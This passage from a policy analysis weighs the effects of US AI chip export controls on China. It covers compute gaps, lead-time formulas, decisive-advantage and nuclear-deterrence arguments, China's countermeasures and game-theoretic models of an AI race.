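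Other observers are more hopeful about China's chips. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, predicts that the Chinese AI chip industry will break free of its constraints in 2027 or 2028, and notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from these chips rose almost fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Huawei has also moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Neither the revenue growth nor the earlier launch conflicts with Epoch AI's forecast. Huawei's revenue can grow quickly in a market with few foreign competitors even if its chips are inferior, and launching a chip sooner does not supply the memory needed to build it in large numbers.

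### Why China has bought so few H200s

Since January 2026 Chinese companies have had legal access to a much better chip, the H200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. But around 600,000 more H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

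Those chips amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Beijing is forgoing them to make China less dependent on US technology, even though Chinese companies need more compute. It had already banned purchases of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip in 2025, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress. The Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon are benefiting. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) forecasts that they will dominate the country's AI server market.

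Part of China's shortage is therefore now Beijing's choice, though Beijing might not have made that choice if Washington had never cut off supplies.

### The gap between Chinese and US models

Chinese models trail the best US ones by much less than the difference in chips might suggest. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months, but this is not a measurement of the current gap. In an older benchmark comparison, Stanford HAI found that the difference between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, had narrowed from 8% to 1.7% on some tests (cited in Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). This is only an indirect measure of China's position, because US companies release open-weight models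 too. Small differences in benchmark scores can also hide large ones on harder tasks.

Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters for a report in The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute.

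A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the US frontier as the last. The lag grows by about a month for every month without a release, which adds three months to the average if the company releases a model every six months, and six months if it releases one every year. But the expectation assumes a complete cut-off, while the rule does not cover smaller rentals and lets operators apply for licences.

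Z.AI's delay is weaker evidence about the role of chips. The rule on overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay, although it could push the release into 2027. One of the anonymous sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Distillation saves much of the compute that the stronger model's developer spent on training it to produce good answers.

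Chip controls cannot stop distillation, since the developer needs only ordinary access to the US model. OpenAI and Anthropic have to detect and block it themselves. The contribution of distillation is hard to express in H100-equivalents, but it helps explain how companies with so much less compute stay close to their US rivals. A developer still needs chips to train and run its own model, and one that learns mainly from a rival's answers will find it hard to overtake that rival.

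### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to the best US systems at a reported fraction of the cost, and critics of the controls often cite them. The company trained both on H800s, as Jin and colleagues note. The October 2022 rule still allowed these chips, which differed from the H100 mainly in having slower links between chips. DeepSeek's success shows that the first version of the controls was badly designed and that good engineers could cope with slow links, but it is little evidence of how DeepSeek would have done without powerful Nvidia chips.

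DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes the delay of DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips, and reports that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware. Software is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that developers need for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

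DeepSeek was not unusual in this. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, found that only two of the models it listed as developed exclusively in China had used Chinese chips for training.

### What a small gap can and cannot show

A gap of a few months between models is compatible with a very large difference in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a rival with a third as much compute has what OpenAI had about nine and a half months earlier (log 3 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.79 years). Followers can also copy published methods and distil the leader's models, so they need less compute than the leader did to reach a given level. Benchmarks test one copy of a model, so they do not measure how many customers the developer can serve or how many experiments it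 can run at once.

Judging the controls requires comparing the actual gap with the gap that would exist without them. If Chinese companies had been free to buy as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for, they might have caught up or even taken the lead, in which case a gap of several months would be a considerable success for the policy. If they would have been just as far behind anyway, the controls had no effect on the gap. Today's gap is consistent with both possibilities. A larger gap wouldn't prove that the controls work either, since Beijing's refusal of the H200s or US spending on data centres could also have caused it.

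The November 2026 rule may allow a better test, because it should hurt companies that rent computing power overseas, such as Moonshot, more than those that rely on chips inside China. Researchers could compare how the two groups' release dates and benchmark scores change. They would need to account for the new safeguards against distillation, which arrived at about the same time, and the results would still be uncertain because so few companies are involved.

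### Economic and military effects

Weaker chips raise costs for Chinese companies. Epoch AI calculates that the Ascend 950DT, if priced at around $20,000, delivers less than a third as much 4-bit performance per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A chip shortage may contribute to this gap by limiting how many customers they can serve, but lower prices and giving models away could also explain it.

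There is even less evidence on military power. FDD says that the controls slow the Chinese military's adoption of AI but does not estimate by how much. Chinese procurement records show that a university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Analysing intelligence with a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, so the armed forces could probably meet many of their needs even if China as a whole were short of compute. The controls seem more likely to hold back military uses that depend on the best models or on running huge numbers of copies.

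### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Many opponents of the controls accept that they hurt China now but think they will help it in the long run. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in 2025 by ITIF, a US technology think tank, argues that when Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and experience with demanding customers. Nvidia, it argues, loses money that it could have spent on research. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that sales to China would keep Chinese customers reliant on US technology.

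ITIF points to Huawei's progress from the Ascend 910, which TSMC made in 2019, to the 910B, made in mainland China by 2022, and then the 910C. It cites analysts who expected the newest chips to match the H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost. They were close on speed, since ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100. But the 910C is poor evidence of self-sufficiency, because Epoch AI reports that specialists who took one apart found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

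FDD replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. US semiconductor controls began to take shape only after 2019. China still cannot reliably make several key inputs, including advanced lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei cannot meet demand even within China, and that Beijing will create a market for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the claim about creating a market.

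China's programme began before the controls, but the controls might have accelerated it. ITIF lists three rounds of the national fund: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The faster growth in the third round is what one would expect if the controls had led Beijing to spend more, though three rounds are too few to establish that they did.

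There is better evidence that the controls changed how Chinese developers work. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy announcements, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for US ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. The comparison with US projects makes a worldwide trend a less likely explanation, but the association does not prove that the controls caused the change. Because Chinese companies publish many of their models, US developers can learn from these methods too.

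ITIF and FDD disagree mainly about whether to sell finished chips to China. ITIF supports restricting chipmaking tools, and FDD counts those restrictions among the main reasons China cannot replace Nvidia. If a shortage of tools and memory limits Huawei, extra Chinese orders will do little to raise its output, and refusing to sell Nvidia chips will deprive China of compute at little long-term risk. The case for selling gets stronger as those shortages ease, because Huawei could then use the extra demand to make more and better chips.

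### What the controls cost the United States and its allies

Nvidia put its losses from the April 2025 restriction on the H20 at $5.5 billion, according to ITIF. The lost sales since then are probably larger, because China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s since their introduction in 2024. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", in an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Nvidia can recover much of this money from customers in other countries as long as they want more chips than it can make. The Chinese government, rather than the US government, is now blocking most H200 sales.

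The burden on allies falls mainly on companies that make chipmaking tools. ITIF acknowledges that limiting these exports imposes real costs on US and allied suppliers but gives no figure. The largest suppliers depend on sales to China, so they could lose substantial revenue if governments closed the remaining gaps. Some data-centre operators in South-East Asia also face losses because they bought expensive Nvidia hardware to serve Chinese customers and must now find other customers or apply for licences.

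## How a lead in computing power could become a decisive advantage

The United States has several times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Some supporters of export controls believe that even a modest lead could grow until China could not counter it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of his chapter on the subject, the holder could use it to form a "singleton", a single body that makes decisions for the whole world.

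Ordinary leads fall far short of a decisive advantage. A company with the best AI models may take most of the market, but its competitors can keep working on better ones. Military leads have limits too. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of the US and Russia. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far stronger, but the US cannot dictate to Russia on matters the Russian government cares about deeply, because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation. Either country could destroy the other, but domination may be much harder, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out.

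Govind Pimpale proposes a more practical test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*: an actor has a decisive advantage if it could stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and would plausibly be willing to do so. The size of a lead matters more than being first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that US supremacy would not automatically follow if the United States reached superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) a week before China.

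For a lead in chips to become decisive, five things have to be true:

1. The leader gets much more compute than its rivals and keeps it.
2. The extra compute speeds up its AI research, above all once AI does the research.
3. Its lead in capability widens faster than rivals can copy or steal its work.
4. Its better AI provides military or economic means that rivals cannot answer.
5. It is willing to use those means, or rivals believe that it is.

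Even if each of these had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be only about 17%.

### Whether more chips mean faster research

The lead in chips looks fairly secure until at least 2028 because Chinese factories are far behind, although smuggling and overseas rentals already narrow it. How much the lead speeds up research depends on how developers use the chips. They need compute to train models, run experiments and, increasingly, run AI systems that do research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) stresses that this last use is inference, so the stock of chips determines how much research AI can do.

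*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. Developers have already begun to automate this work. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

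In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI so quickly that years of progress took months or less. Whether better software alone could cause this depends partly on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. If doubling all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, *r* is 1. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more research labour than the next one requires, so progress accelerates. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, because ideas become harder to find faster than the labour grows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

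A standard model shows what extra chips would contribute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it, for a world in which AI does all the research, as:

**rate of software progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)**

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, C is the compute used for research and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when additional researchers duplicate one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model, the time needed to raise A from one level to another is proportional to 1 ÷ C^λ. If λ were 0.5, a country with ten times its rival's compute would progress about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5), so gains that took the rival three years would take it about 11 months. This holds whether or not there is an explosion, but assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

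The main doubt about an explosion is whether software can improve so quickly without more chips. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some of the most important software innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from larger runs, and automated researchers could not repeat it with a fixed stock of chips. The post's author, who is giving personal views rather than Epoch AI's, leans against an explosion for this reason but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at roughly 15%.

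Time is another constraint because large training runs take months. Ord shows that growth cannot approach a vertical line unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

If AI research depends heavily on experiments and large training runs, a sudden leap in capability is less likely, but chips are more valuable because a rival cannot make up for a shortage with better software. Export controls would then be better at preserving an ordinary lead than at producing a decisive one.

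### How long a lead lasts

A simple formula converts a lead in compute into a lead in time. It uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the savings from better software. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both sides' totals grow by a factor g each year. After t years the follower's total has grown by g^t, and it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives:

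**lead time in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)**

With a tenfold ratio and twelvefold yearly growth, this is ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

Twelvefold growth is what results if training compute quadruples each year and software becomes three times as efficient, and it is probably too low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year. For software, the author of the Epoch AI post personally guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, whereas a widely used older estimate was threefold. If that guess is right, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, and a tenfold lead in compute is worth only about seven months:

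| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead with 3 times the compute | Lead with 10 times | Lead with 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 5.7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10× | 50× | 3.4 months | 7.1 months | 14 months |
| 50× | 250× | 2.4 months | 5.0 months | 10 months |

A lead in time grows with the logarithm of the leader's advantage in computing power, so doubling the lead requires squaring the advantage, for example from tenfold to a hundredfold. Faster growth in computing power shortens the lead in months even if the advantage stays the same, but the capability gap does not shrink because each month brings more progress.

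The formula assumes that both sides have equally good software and grow at the same rate, but export controls can slow the follower's growth. If the follower's software still improved tenfold a year but its compute only doubled, its effective compute would grow twentyfold, and it would need about nine months instead of seven to reach the leader's present level. Meanwhile, the leader would pull further ahead.

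In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judged that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### Theft and copying

A rival can narrow the gap by stealing a model's weights. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. He cites experts at the research organisation RAND, who thought that reliable defences were years away. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind, limited mainly by the compute they have to adapt and run stolen models.

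Once AI did the research, a thief with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, so it would fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

A rival can also copy the leader's advances without a break-in, though this takes longer. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. If a rival started with a tenth of the leader's compute and increased it fivefold each year, it would match the leader's current capability in five to six months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, concludes that AI leads do not last because the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Benchmark scores are only weak evidence for this, and a leader could slow the copying by keeping its best models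 for its own research, though it would lose revenue.

New technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate everyone else. In a note Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection is weaker when applied to a superpower that already has most of the world's AI chips.

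Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that if progress keeps accelerating, even a project that starts just behind the leader may be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. Ord also expects self-improving AI to widen a lead of a few months. But Pimpale notes that Bostrom's generation often imagined AI that could improve itself within hours or weeks. Today's systems need long training runs, so he expects progress to superintelligence to take months or years, with several projects advancing at the same time.

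### Whether better AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

China, Russia and the United States could each survive an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. To dominate another nuclear power, a state would have to destroy nearly all of that power's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that control them, or shoot down the ones that were launched.

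Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes a detailed case that a large AI lead could achieve this by the mid-2030s. In his view, a disarming attack is physically possible but too expensive. AI could do most of the engineering and design work that makes military equipment costly, so the leader could afford:

- radar and laser satellites that search for submarines and mobile missile launchers;
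- underwater drones that follow the submarines;
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

He illustrates the change with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices the defence loses any spending contest, but it would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

His figures do not quite support this. The example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but he forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, production makes up 31% to 51% of spending, and the rest is research, development and overheads. If AI removed all of the rest, costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, production would also have to become roughly 70% to 80% cheaper,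 and part of that cost is materials and physical labour.

The physical problems are also severe. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that searchers would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that radar barely penetrates seawater, and that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker would have to find every submarine. With an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Missile defences might stop some of the surviving warheads, but the attacker could never rehearse the operation against the real target.

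The defender has cheap countermeasures too, such as decoys, nets over roads and recordings of submarine noise. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, adds that a state facing near-perfect missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. But a defender can only use these measures in time if it knows it needs them. New satellites and interceptors would be visible, but a rival might not notice that AI had made the leader much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks this could create dangerous periods in which one side's forces are vulnerable.

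An economic lead would not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Fearon observes that North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector are much more vulnerable, and the country leading in AI might be able to coerce many of them long before it could dominate China.

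Armed forces also take time to adopt new inventions. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but as Fearon points out, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design choices and work the drones into military operations. Automated factories might shorten this process, but a seven-month lead would still leave little time for testing, training and changes in military doctrine.

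### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some senior officers later argued for attacking the Soviet Union while it still could not retaliate effectively, but no president attacked. According to Pimpale, President Eisenhower balked at the number of people who would die. Winter-Levy adds that US leaders doubted the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to be the aggressor in another war.

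This restraint might not hold with better weapons. Pimpale estimates that a disarming attack with accurate, low-yield warheads could kill tens of thousands of people rather than tens of millions. The leader might not even have to attack, because a credible threat could make others give way. But technological superiority did not let the United States impose its political will in Vietnam or on the Taliban, so even an overwhelming advantage may not give its holder the control that Bostrom described.

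### The case for a democratic lead

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that so many countries would join that the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

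In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that AI's ability to help build better AI might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) put more emphasis on safety. In it, he argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He also warned that democracies might turn AI against their own citizens, and called for firm limits on its use for domestic surveillance and propaganda.

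Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about safety in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to do extra work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. By the lag formula, a country with a seven-month lead could pause for up to seven months without falling behind its rival, while a country with no lead would fall behind as soon as it paused. Aschenbrenner also feared that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, a fear that Rendall and colleagues accept as reasonable.

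### Replies to the case

A lead allows more time for safety only if the leader slows down. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has announced a policy of global AI dominance but has shown little concern for alignment. The leading companies also face pressure not to slow down. As Brundage pointed out in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Several competing companies share the national lead, so one that pauses alone may lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up.

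A lead of six or seven months may also be too short. Scher and colleagues think the world may need to postpone superintelligence for decades until it is safe to build. If AI research accelerated, the same advantage in chips would give an even shorter lead, just when developers most needed to be careful. AI systems might do much more safety research each month, but people would first have to find out whether they could trust the results.

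Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not use sabotage or a preventive attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and would then either accept US terms or be unable to resist them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan could be carried out without unacceptable sacrifices.

Other critics object to anyone having so much power. Fearon argues that if AI gave its owner godlike abilities, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it, so racing to get it first would make little sense. A US monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. Amodei's coalition would in principle spread the power among several governments, but members without their own chips and leading models would depend on American goodwill.

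Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that if some state is going to have this power, one with elections and independent courts is safer than a one-party state. This is a good argument if a monopoly is unavoidable, but copying, theft and nuclear deterrence all make one less likely. They also make China less likely to gain decisive power by getting ahead, so the main remaining argument for a lead is that it could give the leader a few extra months for safety work, if the leader would use them for that.

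## How the rival power responds to being restricted

A lead gives the United States extra months for safety work only if China doesn't use those months to catch up or hit back, and chip controls give it reasons to do both. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the second state's response then makes the first less safe too. With chips, the process could go like this:

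1. The United States denies China advanced chips and says it wants to keep them out of military hands.
2. China's leaders can't be sure that the aim is so limited, so they prepare for a United States that wants to dominate them.
3. China puts more money into its own chips, gets foreign ones by other routes and withholds exports that the United States needs.
4. Washington takes this as proof of hostile intent, tightens the controls and drops rules that slow its own developers.
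5. Beijing sees its suspicions confirmed and responds again.

American officials and executives have given China plenty of reason to be suspicious. Raimondo said the United States would not let China catch up, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority, and President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

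There is also pressure to drop safeguards. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban never became law. AI companies make similar arguments, though they would want lighter regulation even without a foreign rival. Mutual fear is only part of the problem. The United States and China disagree about Taiwan, for example, and would still disagree if they understood each other's motives perfectly.

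### China's countermeasures

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of several other minerals that chipmakers need, and it has restricted these exports soon after US measures:

| US measure | China's response |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory | 3 December: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
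| 2 April 2025: steep tariffs | 4 April: licence requirement for seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
| 29 September 2025: Entity List restrictions extended to affiliates | 9 October: licence requirement for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |

China imposed the April restrictions in response to tariffs, so chip controls alone do not explain its retaliation. The October rules, the most ambitious, would have required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. The permission requirement resembled the US foreign direct product rule, which also covers goods made in other countries.

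Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October rules for a year, along with its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year. China's April licence requirement and the US controls on AI chips stayed in place. So retaliation won China a concession on export controls. Both governments also stepped back before the new rare-earth rules had taken full effect, which shows that escalation can stop when each side is able to hurt the other.

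Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chips that US rules still allow them to buy. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, after US lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Officials then discouraged purchases, and in 2026 they held up most of the H200s. This is partly defensive, because using fewer US chips makes China less vulnerable if Washington cuts off the supply.

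### When racing pays

Game theory can show when fear of the other side is enough to cause a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side does best by holding back if the other does too, but may race if it fears the other won't.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, provide a model that can produce either game. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which costs both states C. Equally capable states have equal chances if they make the same choice, but a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time if they are fairly sure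 what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a paused rival is therefore worth:

**0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)**

Suppose that losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, so that C is 1. The first number in each cell is the US payoff and the second is China's:

| C = 1: prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **US races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

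If China pauses, the United States gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If China races, racing is again better, by 0.28 to 0.06. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 0.28, when they could have had 0.50. Now suppose that losing control is four times as bad:

| C = 4: stag hunt | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **US races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

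Once C passes about 1.6, each side no longer wants to race against a rival that has paused, but would still race against one that races. Above about 8.9, each side would pause even if the other raced, because a second reckless competitor would make things worse for everyone.

The type of game also depends on what leaders believe about winning. Suppose the loser still got 0.3 in a safe outcome, perhaps because the winner shared the benefits or could not dominate the loser. The game would then be a stag hunt even with C at 1, because each side would get 0.65 from pausing together and only 0.63 from racing against a paused rival. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if leaders believe that victory brings great power and that losing control would be tolerable or unlikely.

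Even in a stag hunt, each side needs some confidence that the other will pause. Pausing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also pauses is above about 31% when C is 4, or above 79% when C is 2. Governments that worry less about losing control would therefore need much better verification.

In the model, a large lead also affects the two sides differently. Suppose the United States would win 90% of the time if both countries made the same choice. If C was above about 1, the United States would pause whatever China did. China would race even if the United States paused, unless C was at least 3.7, because cutting corners would be its best chance of catching up. Export controls that widen the gap could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

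Oddly, a state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing amounts to building superintelligence slowly and carefully. A real ban would instead leave both sides with whatever the present situation is worth to them. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, but much of their evidence consists of American opinion polls, open letters and a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, which are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

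### More competitors and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that treats safety as a matter of degree. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

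The results below come from their formulas for an enmity of 1, where capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

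Extra competitors usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

A more surprising finding is that teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and one that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. The safest case, in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', seemed plausible in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would lead to powerful AI. It is less plausible now that developers can test their models against their competitors' and compare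 their stocks of chips.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives teams no way to make an agreement, so it isn't an argument against inspections. They accept that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach and suggest that trust or joint projects could reduce the danger. If inspectors confirm that a rival is keeping to a shared limit, the other side has one less reason to rush.

The model also gives some support to export controls. When all capabilities are known, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A longer lead therefore makes the team more careful, while greater enmity makes it less careful. If the controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody has measured either effect for the real controls, so the model does not show which is larger.

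### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises held by those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that if both premises are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

China would have good reason to attack a US project that was about to end its ability to defend itself. The United States could avoid this risk only if China failed to see the danger, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. If China did not see the danger, the main reason for racing would disappear. A project of this size would be hard to hide. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying might let China keep pace and so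 make war less likely, but then the United States would lose its lead.

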